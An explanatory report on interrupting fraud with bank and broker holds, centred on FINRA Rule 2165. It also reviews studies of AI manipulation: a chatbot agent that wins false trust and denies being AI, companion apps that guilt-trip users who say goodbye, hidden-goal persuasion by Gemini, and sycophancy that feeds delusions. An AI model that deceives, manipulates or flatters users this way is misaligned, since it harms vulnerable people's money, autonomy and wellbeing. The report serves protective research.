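# Third-party circuit breakers against AI-powered persuasion of vulnerable people

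## What a third-party circuit breaker is and whom it protects

A third-party circuit breaker is a temporary interruption that gives the target of manipulation time, or contact with someone else, before an act takes effect. Someone other than the manipulator or the target makes the interruption. The term comes from the switch that cuts off an overloaded electrical circuit, and stock exchanges borrowed it for the trading halts they impose after a steep fall in prices. Consumer protection already uses the idea in several forms. Banks hold payments, brokers call a relative the customer has named, and cashiers ask why someone wants $2,000 in gift cards. AI systems can now conduct the kind of conversation on which fraud depends, and similar pauses might limit their manipulation of individuals if anyone can find the right place to put them.

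The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, reported in 2026 that some of the costliest impersonation scams start with a fake security alert, often in the name of a bank. In an invented but ordinary case, a woman of 52 gets a text message about a card payment she does not recognise. She rings the number in the message. The man who answers knows her address, gives her a case number, and tells her that thieves have got into her account and that she must move her savings to a "protected" one within the hour. He asks her to stay on the line and tell nobody, because he says branch staff may be involved. She opens her bank's app, adds the new account as a payee, taps through a scam warning that he has told her to expect, raises her daily limit and sends $18,000, seventy minutes after the text arrived. Baseline's *FBI launches ‘Take a Beat’ campaign* describes a smaller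 real case, in which a caller who already had a woman's personal details posed as Citibank's fraud department and talked her into transferring $950.

Outsiders had several chances to step in. The phone network could have held back the text or interrupted the call. Her husband, in the next room, could have asked whom she was talking to, which is why the caller wanted her to tell nobody. Her bank could have stepped in when she added a new payee, when she raised her limit, or when she sent most of her savings to that payee a few minutes later. The receiving bank could have acted before the thief moved the money on. These firms are intermediaries, meaning that the manipulator or the target has to use their service. Each may know about only part of the scam, such as the (phone) call or the (bank) transfer. Much of the money does pass through banks, however. In 2025 Americans reported larger total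 losses through bank payments than through any other method, with cryptocurrency second, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

### The four parts

A circuit breaker has a trigger, a pause, outside contact and a rule for release. The US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), has rules that contain all four, and its *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) outlines them. The trigger is a firm's reasonable belief that somebody has financially exploited a customer, is doing so or will try to. Financial exploitation means wrongfully taking or using a person's money, including by deception, coercion or undue influence. The pause is a time-limited hold on a withdrawal or trade. For outside contact, the firm can ring a trusted contact, someone the customer named in advance who gains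 no power over the account, and it can report the matter to a state agency. The rule for release is a limit on the hold in business days, which the agency can ask the firm to extend.

What happens when the pause ends determines who has the final word. If the transfer then goes through automatically, the customer can still make it, only later, but if it needs approval from an official or a relative, the pause has begun to turn into a veto. Much of the argument over whether such pauses are soft paternalism, which interferes only to make sure that a choice is informed and voluntary, depends on this difference.

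A circuit breaker's parts can be simple. When a bank teller asks a customer about a large withdrawal, the pause lasts a few minutes and the teller is the outside contact. With a compulsory delay on every large transfer, the amount alone is the trigger, so no suspicion is needed. Friction is any added step, delay or question that slows an action without forbidding it. Every circuit breaker adds friction, but most friction, such as a second password, isn't a circuit breaker because it doesn't give the target time to think or anyone to talk to.

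A warning fails the definition for the same reason. The woman in the example saw one and tapped through it while the caller was talking to her. Public education comes earlier and is aimed at everybody, and it works to a degree. Kieffer, interim president of FINRA's investor education foundation, told a US Senate committee in *Statement of Christine Kieffer* (2026) that short online lessons made people better at recognising fraudulent investments without putting them off legitimate ones. The effect faded, but with a follow-up lesson it lasted at least three months. Some campaigns also teach people to pause by themselves. AARP, the US advocacy group for people over 50, promotes an "active pause" for when people notice unexpected contact, a surge of emotion and a sense of urgency. But the target has to remember the lesson while in the state that the fraudster has worked to produce, and a third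 party does not have to be in that state.

Bans and guardianship are stronger measures. A ban has no release mechanism, and guardianship hands a person's decisions to somebody else for months or years, usually by court order. Refunds come only after the loss, and in the United States victims mostly get none for authorised payment scams, in which they are deceived into making the payment themselves. The customer generally bears no more than $50 of the loss when somebody else initiates an electronic transfer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Elder Financial Exploitation* (2025), but generally bears all of it when deceived into making the transfer. A bill in the 118th Congress would have made the sending and receiving institutions share the loss from such deception, but it did not become law. Because customers bear these losses, they have a strong reason to want an interruption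 before the money leaves, while banks have a rather weak financial reason to provide one.

### Why a pause might work

The FBI lists a "false sense of urgency or isolation" among the most common tactics of scammers. In response, it launched the "Take A Beat" campaign in August 2024, according to WTOP's *FBI wants you to ‘Take A Beat’ as cases of fraud* (2024). The campaign urges people to stop and think before they act on a suspicious request. Urgency keeps the target from checking the request, so a circuit breaker adds a pause that removes the deadline. Isolation keeps anyone else from checking on the target's behalf, so the circuit breaker also brings in an outside contact for a second opinion.

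Another claim is that people in a heated emotional state agree to things they would refuse when calm. Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017) tested this in a laboratory in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*. They recruited 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40, and had them play a rigged reaction-time game for small sums of money. One randomly chosen group lost a larger sum early in each round and then won steadily, to the sound of clapping and cash registers. A second group won early and then lost steadily, to booing and buzzers. A third group won or lost little money and heard no sounds. After each of eight rounds, participants looked for 30 seconds at an advertisement that the FTC had designated as misleading, such as one for a car product that supposedly saved a lot of fuel. They then rated on seven-point scales how far they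 believed the claim and how likely they would be to buy the product.

Among participants whose mood shifted as intended, both the winning group and the losing group reported a stronger intention to buy than the calm group did, but their belief in the advertisements did not differ detectably. The second result may matter more for circuit breakers, because it suggests that arousal can push people towards an act without making them more convinced. If so, a warning that corrects a false belief would miss part of the problem, which a delay might address. But one null result is weak evidence for this, and Kircanski and colleagues call the mechanism unclear.

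The study is weak support for a policy in other ways too. More than four in ten of the people in the two arousal groups did not respond to the game as intended. The researchers left them out of the main analysis, and the effect weakened when they were included. Excluding them left between 20 and 26 people in each combination of mood and age. Participants rated their intention to buy but did not buy anything. Most importantly, the experiment did not test the researchers' sensible advice to put off big decisions until the next day, because no group waited and then rated the advertisements again. Arousal fell between the first and second halves of the session, which took about 35 minutes, but the effect on buying intentions did not change significantly. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a change.

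If the mechanism is roughly right, a pause should help more against some frauds than others. The seventy-minute case relies on fear and on one factual claim, that thieves are in the account. The fear will probably have faded by the next morning, and one call to the number on the back of the bank card is enough to disprove the claim. In romance-baiting, the fraudster builds an emotional relationship by message over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment. The victim may be perfectly calm when she finally makes the payment. She trusts the fraudster and has had weeks to collect reasons for that trust. A day's delay doesn't remove those reasons, and it gives the fraudster time to explain the delay away. Time alone should therefore help most against the panic call, while protection against romance-baiting should depend mostly on the outside contact, and one conversation may well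 not be enough.

This prediction needs two qualifications. An hour's pause does little if the caller stays on the line, so even in the panic case the interruption has to separate the target from the manipulator. Long frauds also have urgent moments, such as when the victim is told she must pay a sudden "tax" to withdraw her profits. A hold could work there, though by then much of the money has gone.

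The difference between short and long frauds matters because some of the largest losses come from long frauds, against which a simple delay should be weakest. According to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), among Americans aged 60 and over who reported a loss in 2024, the 5 per cent who lost more than $100,000 accounted for 68 per cent of the money lost. Their reports often concerned investment scams, romance scams and impersonation. A conversational AI system can also keep up weeks of patient messaging very cheaply.

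### Two senses of vulnerability

Americans filed about 3 million fraud reports with the FTC in 2025 and reported losing $15.9 billion, according to figures Kieffer gave the Senate. Reported losses the year before were $12.5 billion, according to AARP (2026). Most victims never report the fraud, and the FTC has estimated that, with them included, the true losses in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion. Such estimates vary widely with their assumptions. For people aged 60 and over alone, the FTC gives a range from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026) reports the FBI's separate total for internet crime, which overlaps with the FTC's and so cannot be added to it. The FBI also included a section on AI for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses. That is about 4 per cent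 of the losses it counted, and probably an undercount, since victims often cannot know whether a machine wrote the messages.

A circuit breaker could protect people based on a category they belong to or the circumstances they are in. US brokerage rules use a category, the "specified adult", which covers anyone aged 65 or over and any younger adult whom the firm reasonably believes to have a mental or physical impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests. A circumstance-based approach would cover situational vulnerability, a heightened exposure to manipulation that comes from something like grief, loneliness, debt or fear and can affect anyone at any age. The Senate Special Committee on Aging focuses on older people, but it also points to circumstances when it notes that fraud schemes often target people who face loneliness, isolation or depression.

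The data support the age criterion less than its popularity suggests. Fletcher (2025), in *FTC Data Insights*, showed that in the FTC's 2024 reports, people aged 18 to 59 were more likely than people aged 60 and over to report losing money, and much more likely to report losses to online shopping, investment and job scams. Older people filed many reports, but about 74 per cent of those mentioned no loss, often because the person had spotted the fraud in time. In a survey by Kieffer's foundation, 63 per cent of consumers said they would invest in a hypothetical scheme full of warning signs, compared with 59 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Age differences in trust and fraud*, found no consensus on whether older people fall victim more easily, and Alberts (2026), in *Spot the Scam*, calls the literature mixed.

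The size of the loss does rise with age. The median reported loss in 2024 was $900 among people 60 and over and $1,650 among people 80 and over, the highest of any age group. These medians understate the danger, because people 60 and over reported losing nearly $2.4 billion across 109,580 reports, an average of roughly $22,000. Adjusted for population, they were nearly twice as likely as younger adults to report a six-figure loss. This may be partly because older people have more savings to lose, since victims who move money to "protect" it often lose whatever they have available. If so, age indicates how much a person could lose more than it indicates poor judgement. A firm deciding where to put its pauses still has good reason to look harder at an older customer's large transfer.

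These figures rely on voluntary reports, and only about 45 per cent of the 2024 fraud reports included an age. Someone other than the victim, typically a relative or carer, filed roughly 16 per cent of the reports about victims aged 80 and over, and the median loss in those reports was $6,000. Some of the worst cases therefore come to light only when another person finds out, and the low rate of loss among older people may partly reflect underreporting.

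An experiment avoids that problem. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, published in *JAMA Network Open*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) staged a fake scam on 644 participants in a long-running study of ageing around Chicago. In late 2021 they sent letters and emails from an invented "US Retirement Protection Task Force" about suspicious activity on the recipient's file, and a live agent then tried to phone each person twice. Of the participants, 441 never spoke to the agent, 97 did but questioned the call or refused to cooperate, and 106 (16.4 per cent) went along without scepticism or gave information away. About 12 per cent of the whole sample shared personal information, and close to 5 per cent gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. The 106 were slightly more than half of the 203 people who spoke to the agent.

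The experiment included no younger people, so it does not show that older people are easier to deceive. The participants were 85.6 years old on average, mostly white women, and well educated. The experiment can test other signs of vulnerability within old age, and several of them did not distinguish the people who went along from those who didn't. Of the 106 people who went along, 91 did not have dementia. They were no lonelier or more depressed than the rest, and not detectably poorer or older, but they did know less about scams. The finding on loneliness seems to conflict with work that Kieffer cites, in which loneliness was one of three risk factors common to most types of scam. Both findings may be right, because a brief call about retirement benefits offers a lonely person very little, while a romance fraud offers companionship. If so, situational vulnerability depends on whether the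 fraud offers something that the person's situation makes them want, and no single list of vulnerable situations will work for every fraud.

The evidence on emotion also points away from age as the source of vulnerability. Kieffer told the Senate that older adults might be particularly vulnerable to the effects of heightened emotion on decisions. He cited an early brief on the rigged-game experiment, which reported an effect in older participants but none in younger ones. In the journal version, Kircanski and colleagues tested the difference between the age groups directly and found it was not significant. Older participants reported more willingness to buy in every mood, but this gap was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for processing speed, and they thought it was too early to interpret it.

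Firms still have a practical reason to like the category, because they already have a customer's date of birth on file but have to infer grief or fear from conduct, such as a first payment to a stranger or a refusal to hang up the phone. FINRA has begun to move towards conduct in its own proposals. *Regulatory Notice 26-02* contains a draft rule for a short "speed bump", which a broker could use for a customer of any age or capacity when it reasonably believes that fraud is under way. Like the existing rule on holds, it would be a safe harbour, which protects a firm from liability if it acts within stated conditions but does not oblige it to act. The woman with the fake security alert was 52 and in good health, so if she had kept her savings with a broker, only the proposed safe harbour would have covered a hold on her transfer.

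## How AI systems manipulate individuals, and how well it works

The man behind the fake security alert lied about thieves in the woman's account, but harmful influence does not always involve a lie, and a pause that exposes lies may do little against other kinds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines persuasion as any attempt to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can weigh. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias. Deception is one form of manipulation, in which the manipulator deliberately creates a false belief.

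Suppose a chatbot is urging a widower to move his savings into a new fund. It is using rational persuasion if it says, "It charges 0.2 per cent a year and yours charges 1.5, so go through both fact sheets with your daughter", and the figures are right. It is manipulating him if it says, "Your wife always said you put things off. Will you let her down again tonight?" The claim about his wife may be true, but the appeal exploits his grief and gives him no information about the fund. It is deceiving him if it falsely says, "Your old fund will block withdrawals from midnight." He could expose the deception by phoning his old fund, but a call couldn't refute the remark about his wife. Against that remark, a pause would have to work by letting the feeling subside or by putting him in touch with someone who recognises the manipulation.

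Researchers measure how often a chatbot appeals to guilt and whether its users then change their minds. They can measure both without settling whether a chatbot has intentions, and so whether it can manipulate anyone "deliberately".

The harm can come from a criminal who uses an AI system to deceive a target. The company that runs the system is then an intermediary and could in principle step in. The harm can also come from the AI service itself, when its design or training pushes users towards something that profits the company or merely pleases the users at the time. In that case the company is the manipulator, or close to it, so a pause it controls is hardly a third-party circuit breaker.

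### Criminals who use AI

Romance-baiting looks like the fraud best suited to a chatbot that can sustain long conversations. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, draws on interviews with 145 insiders from the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, many of them survivors of trafficking. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on finding targets and building trust, mostly by text and from scripts. Senior staff then took over to extract the money. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards described daily use of ChatGPT to translate, polish or draft replies. None described a compound that had automated all of the trust-building. The main reason was that forced labour still cost less than the AI models.

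To test whether AI could do that work, the researchers built an AI agent on two commercial models, both outdated by late 2026, and compared it with human operators. They recruited volunteers around a university and told them they would get to know two people over WhatsApp. One partner was the AI agent, and the other was a university employee with six hours' training in the scammers' methods. The volunteers had platonic text conversations with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers then filled in three standard questionnaires on trust and closeness, and the researchers averaged the results into one score.

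Among the 22 people who finished, the AI agent earned significantly more trust than the human operators (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap). It also got 46 per cent of them to install its app, compared with 18 per cent for the human operators. The agent's advantage was clearest in emotional trust, while the difference in how reliable the partner seemed was not significant. Volunteers sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the agent. Some briefly suspected it was a machine, but nearly all of them accepted its denials.

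The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks from those numbers. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and among the remaining 22 the gap in compliance amounts to about six people. The agent recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle game, each under a different pretext, so the apps themselves may explain some of the gap. The human operators were also staff on an unusual work assignment, not experienced fraudsters working under threat. The experiment provides decent evidence that an AI agent can keep up a false friendship for a week and get a small favour out of it, but little evidence that it does this better than a professional criminal.

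Gressel and colleagues also ran three widely used moderation filters over 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations, each of which stopped before any theft. The filters flagged some of them, but always for the wrong reason, as when one classed a friendly remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. One of the filters caught 97.6 per cent of artificial tax scams, which were full of threats and deadlines. A trigger that scans messages for signs of danger might therefore catch a call meant to cause panic but miss the weeks of friendly chat that come before some of the largest losses. Asking the chat partner whether they are an AI is no protection either, because in a separate test three commercial models playing the romantic partner never admitted to being AI.

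The evidence on email comes from much larger samples. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, targeted 7,741 employees of a German university with simulated phishing emails, which try to lure the reader to a fraudulent link, as part of the university's security training. For 3,310 of the employees, an automated system searched the web for the person's email address, wrote a short profile from the results and used it to compose a personalised message. Most of the others got a generic email written by either a person or AI. The personalised emails drew clicks from 10.0 per cent of recipients, compared with 4.1 per cent for the generic human email and 3.7 per cent for the generic AI one.

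That near-tripling probably overstates the effect of personalisation. Most people who got a generic email had no public information online, and they may have differed from the others in other ways too. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people with public profiles. Their click rates ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 per cent across subgroups and averaged about 6 per cent, so personalisation seems to have somewhat less than doubled the click rate among comparable people. Among those who got personalised emails, people with the longest profiles clicked least, at 6.3 per cent, compared with more than 12 per cent for people with shorter ones. This may be because the models paraphrased more when they had more information, and the personal details got lost.

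A human specialist, who spent seven minutes on each of 100 emails, did much better, getting 24 clicks from the 99 that arrived. But the AI emails cost less than three cents each, or about 30 cents per click, while each of the specialist's clicks took roughly half an hour of skilled work. The staff knew that a test was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates. The university also let the emails past its spam filter, though this may have made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

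A smaller trial in 2025 tested AI-written phishing emails on older people. Reuters reporters had AI chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most convincing. Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, then sent several of these to each of 108 volunteers from a retirement community and a seniors' computer club in California. About 11 per cent clicked. The trial had no younger participants or human-written emails for comparison, and the hand-picking may have raised the rate, so it shows little more than that such emails work on some older people.

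None of these numbers measures how often people lose their savings. A click alone usually costs the target nothing. To lose her savings, she still has to enter her details or call a number, believe whoever answers, and approve a payment that her bank may question. People drop out at every step. For instance, most of those who went along with the fake government scam that Yu and colleagues staged did not give away any digits of their Social Security number. Installing a free app to please a new friend is also a much smaller step than sending that friend $50,000.

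A third party can still intervene during the later steps. One of the Reuters volunteers, an 85-year-old retired doctor, clicked on a fake discount offer in the trial. The previous Christmas, he had given his card details to a real scam, and his bank blocked the $200 charge. But a high drop-out rate does not protect the public as a whole, because a million personalised emails cost $30,000 at three cents each, and a criminal can cover that with one or two large thefts.

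### Services that push their own users

AI companies used to train chatbots largely on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. This encouraged sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. Training methods have since broadened, but human feedback still plays a central part, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Companies' commercial interest in longer sessions is a separate pressure, probably strongest in companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an artificial character. Some legislatures have begun to regulate these apps.

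De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They ran 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps, with another AI model writing the user's lines, and ended each conversation with a farewell. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of the replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt, a hint of something the user would miss, or a character who grabs the user's arm. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. These are rates per simulated goodbye, and only 12 to 23 per cent of conversations in three sets of real chats contained a farewell.

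The researchers then tested whether the pressure works. In their experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with a companion bot for 15 minutes and said goodbye, and the bot gave one of six replies at random. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the bot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics kept people for between 42 and 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave.

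There is good reason to call the tactic manipulation, because people who keep typing while saying they want to leave are not simply enjoying the company. The harm in the experiment was small, however, at about a minute of paid participants' time. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to give up the app. The audit also cannot show whether the companies designed these replies or the models picked up the style from fiction and user-written characters.

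In nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, Akbulut and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 3 Pro with a set of information cards that leaned the same way as the model. Some participants talked to a version of the model with instructions to use manipulative techniques, and others to a version with instructions not to deceive. Both versions had a hidden goal. In the financial experiments, the goal was to steer people towards either a safe fund or a risky one, and participants could then stake a small bonus, worth a dollar in the US, on their choice.

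Both versions of the model changed more minds about the funds than the cards did, and both got more people to stake the bonus. On health the model did much less well, and the version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already held. The researchers counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, only in the conversations about public policy. The cues appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the version with manipulative instructions and 8.8 per cent of replies from the version with only a hidden goal, yet the two did about equally well on every public policy measure. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views.

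A model with something to sell will therefore sometimes manipulate people without being told to. Counting manipulative phrases is also a poor way to measure how much a conversation has influenced someone. A circuit breaker triggered by such phrases would interrupt many people the model hadn't influenced and miss many it had. Some of the model's success may have come from ordinary explanation, since a chatbot, unlike a card, can answer questions. The experiments also left out companionship, romance and personalised attacks on vulnerable people, the cases that matter most for a circuit breaker.

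### How often it happens in real conversations

The largest count comes from Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They used AI classifiers to sort 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion, and 0.048 per cent contained signs that such a distortion had occurred. Roughly one in 300 showed a user in a severely vulnerable state, such as an acute crisis, and harmful potential was more common where users were more vulnerable. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

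The most common mechanism was sycophantic agreement, which users often sought, so these figures are not rates of manipulation. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with distorting potential got more approval than average, so a user might well resent being interrupted during one. The figures also count conversations rather than people, and cover one company's general assistant, where companionship is a minor use. Even so, at this rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential.

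Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological damage from a chatbot. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2 per cent the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to run much longer after either side had expressed romantic interest or friendship. Because the researchers chose people who reported harm, these figures can't show how common such cases are. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), but nobody knows what share of all cases that is.

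A chatbot can also fail a vulnerable user by asking fewer questions over time. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied about 47,000 messages from conversations with Replika, Character.AI and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In one part of the data, 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks, and it asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as the weeks went on. When the source of the distress was internal, it also became more likely to set a boundary or refer the user to outside help than to challenge what they said. The study had repeated conversations only for GPT-4.1, and it measured the model's replies, not what happened to the users. If the pattern is general, a chatbot becomes less likely to question a user's thinking as the relationship continues, when a victim of a long fraud would most need it to.

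None of these logs measures how often an AI service persuades people to hand over money. The evidence that AI poses a financial danger is mainly about criminals, while the evidence about AI services concerns users' time, beliefs and mental health.

### What AI changes for anyone designing a pause

Workers in the compounds drop targets who have little money, ask awkward questions or reply slowly, because these people aren't worth weeks of a worker's time. When an approach costs only a few cents, people with modest savings become worth targeting, and a bank that pauses only older customers' large transfers would miss them. For now, this applies more to emails and first contacts than to long relationships, given what the insiders said about the price of forced labour.

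Delay alone is also less effective against an AI agent. A human operator with a quota may give up on a victim whose bank has held a payment for several days, but an AI agent has no quota and can send a kind message every morning until the hold ends. The agent in the WhatsApp experiment already had a component that restarted the conversation after a long silence, unless the person seemed to have signed off. This strengthens the case for having someone outside the conversation contact the victim, rather than extending the hold.

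Personalisation seems to matter less than people often fear. It made the university emails somewhat less than twice as effective, and Akbulut and colleagues describe earlier research on tailored messages as conflicting, with large gains in one study and only small ones in another. But personalisation does undermine any trigger that relies on many people receiving the same text. Czybik and colleagues found that their emails were easier to detect by features that stayed the same across messages, such as the senders' names. A scammer can reword every message for free, but opening a new bank account for each payment is harder, so the account receiving the money may be a better trigger than the wording of the messages.

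Live coaching is the least tested change, and no experiment described here measured it. Fraudsters already tell victims what to say to bank staff, and a chatbot could supply an answer to each question as the bank asks it, to thousands of customers at once. The insiders' accounts suggest that this is some way off, since the compounds leave the final extraction to their most skilled people, who can improvise when a victim resists. But conversational AI produces quick, plausible replies very easily, and the agent in the WhatsApp experiment overcame doubts about whether it was human. It would be prudent to assume that the manipulator can see the bank's questions and answer them immediately, in which case a fixed list of questions on a screen would give little protection. A conversation at a counter, with the phone put away, would at least make the customer answer in her own words.

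## Holds that financial firms may place on a payment

A US broker who refuses to send a customer's money where she asks may be breaking FINRA's rules. These require firms to observe standards of commercial honour, forbid them to misuse customers' money and regulate how they transfer accounts to other firms. According to a 2020 FINRA notice, some firms worried before 2018 that nothing in the rules explicitly let them delay a suspicious withdrawal. Rule 2165, in force since February 2018, lets them do so for "specified adults". An amendment in March 2022 extended this permission to trades, because selling an investment can cost a customer tax and surrender charges even if the cash never leaves the account.

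### How a hold works under Rule 2165

Suppose a 71-year-old woman asks her broker to sell $80,000 of shares and wire the proceeds to a trading platform recommended by a man she met online three months ago. Her age makes her a "specified adult" under the rule, so the firm doesn't need to assess her health. For a customer under 65, the firm could infer an impairment from its dealings with him. The impairment can be temporary, such as an addiction or a passing illness. The rule therefore covers some situational vulnerability, though probably not ordinary grief or loneliness.

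The surveyor's age brings her within the rule, but to hold the payment, the firm must also reasonably believe that someone is exploiting her financially or will try to. FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* doesn't define "reasonable belief" or attach a probability to it. But the firm must record the finding behind the hold, and FINRA can ask to see that record, so the firm needs grounds it can put in writing. A large sum and an elderly customer would hardly be enough, but a first payment to a platform that appeared last month, from a customer who seems to be reading out her answers, probably would be. The protection depends on whether the firm's belief was reasonable when it acted, so the firm doesn't have to be right.

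The rule's definition of exploitation includes acts by a legal guardian or someone who holds power of attorney for the customer, so a relative with full legal authority over an account can be the suspect.

The broker who takes a customer's call cannot place the hold. Only staff in supervisory, compliance or legal roles can place, extend or end one, and the firm must list their job titles in its written procedures. This helps separate the decision from a broker who may be too close to the customer or may lose income if she moves her money. The firm must also start an internal review of the facts at once.

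Within two business days the firm must tell everyone with authority over the account, including the surveyor, that it has placed a hold and why. It must also tell her trusted contact, if she has one. An email or a voicemail is enough. The firm can leave out anyone it cannot reach and anyone it reasonably believes to be involved, so if her son is her trusted contact and seems to be behind the request, it need not alert him. It is harder to keep the news from the man online, because the surveyor will quite likely tell him about the hold herself. He can then coach her for the firm's next call.

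The hold can last for up to 15 business days at first, and the firm can extend it twice if it meets further conditions.

| Longest total hold | What the firm needs |
|---|---|
| 15 business days (3 weeks) | A reasonable belief that exploitation has happened, is happening or will be attempted |
| 25 business days (5 weeks) | An internal review that supports the belief |
| 55 business days (11 weeks) | The same, and a report to a state regulator, a state agency or a court |

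The agency is usually adult protective services (APS), the public service that investigates the abuse of older and disabled adults. The surveyor cannot end the hold by insisting on the payment. The firm can lift the hold, and a regulator, agency or court can end it early or extend it beyond 55 days. FINRA accepts an informal request from an authority, even a phone call, as grounds for an extension if the firm records the request, so a firm can hold a customer's money for months without a court order.

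The surveyor's other payments must go through during the hold. FINRA allows a firm to hold a particular suspicious withdrawal, but not a payment it does not suspect, such as a regular mortgage payment. Otherwise, suspicion about one transfer would give the firm roughly a guardian's control over all her finances, and she could miss her bills because someone tried to cheat her. Some firms prefer to flag the whole account, since a fraudster whose first request fails may try a second. FINRA tolerates this if the firm has a process for letting legitimate payments through and uses it.

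### Why firms may hold a payment but need not

Rule 2165 is a safe harbour, so a firm that does nothing about the surveyor's $80,000 does not break it. A firm that follows the rule is protected from charges under FINRA's rules on honourable conduct, misuse of customers' money and account transfers. The protection covers only those rules, so it doesn't by itself stop the surveyor from suing her broker.

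The power to place holds could tempt a firm to keep the money of a customer who wants to move her savings to a competitor. Such a withdrawal is large and unusual, so the firm could claim to find it suspicious. FINRA has warned that it would discipline a firm that did this.

Whether it is enough to permit firms to hold payments, without requiring them to, depends on what the firms have to gain. Carlin, Umar and Yi argue in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* that regulators often settle for permission because there are too many possible monitors to reward them all, and because some misconduct is so well hidden that it would be unfair to punish a firm for missing it. Both reasons apply to romance-baiting, in which the customer may assure the firm that nothing is wrong. A duty backed by penalties might also push firms to hold far too many payments, since every missed fraud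 would be an offence, while most needless holds would only lose them some goodwill.

Brokers, like banks, have only a weak financial reason to interrupt a payment, and a hold takes staff time and may anger the client. Firms will therefore probably use a voluntary power less often than their customers would want. FINRA expects some firms to see little in its newest proposal except a risk of complaints and legal action. It also concedes that a firm could face complaints for *not* using a power it had, so a safe harbour may create some pressure to act even without a duty. A legislature that wants every firm to act has to require the delay by law.

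Some firms reserve the right to hold payments through the agreement that customers sign when they open an account, instead of relying on the safe harbour. In FINRA's 2020 survey, about a quarter of firms had agreements that allowed holds on trades. Only 22 firms had ever placed such a hold, and most of those did so no more than ten times a year.

FINRA's rules bind only brokers. Many states have their own laws, which usually also cover investment advisers, and by 2020 five had extended the powers to every kind of financial professional, according to Carlin and colleagues. In *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*, Almazora (2026) reports that the Senate unanimously passed a bill on 18 November 2026 that would let mutual funds that opt in delay a payout for 15 business days, and for another 10 if they confirm exploitation. The House had already passed it by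 414 votes to 2, and industry groups were urging the president to sign it. The bill covers the same people as Rule 2165, which is also optional.

### Why FINRA wants holds of up to 145 business days

The case for longer holds rests largely on an anonymous survey that FINRA sent to all of its roughly 3,500 member firms in early 2020, when the limit was still 25 business days. Of the 238 firms that replied, some had placed holds, and about 53 per cent of those had been unable to resolve a matter within the 25 days. The most common reason was that a state agency or a court was still considering it. Other common reasons were that the customer did not answer the firm's inquiries or did not believe that anyone was exploiting her. Among the firms that had missed the limit, 59 per cent said such matters took an average of 51 to 100 days to resolve.

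FINRA responded in its 2022 amendment by setting the limit at 55 business days. In January 2026, it proposed in Regulatory Notice 26-02 to add three extensions of 30 business days each, which would raise the maximum to 145 business days, or 29 weeks. The National Adult Protective Services Association had told FINRA that adult protective services investigations of all kinds take about 55 business days on average, that financial cases are often the slowest, and that many cases stay open for more than a year.

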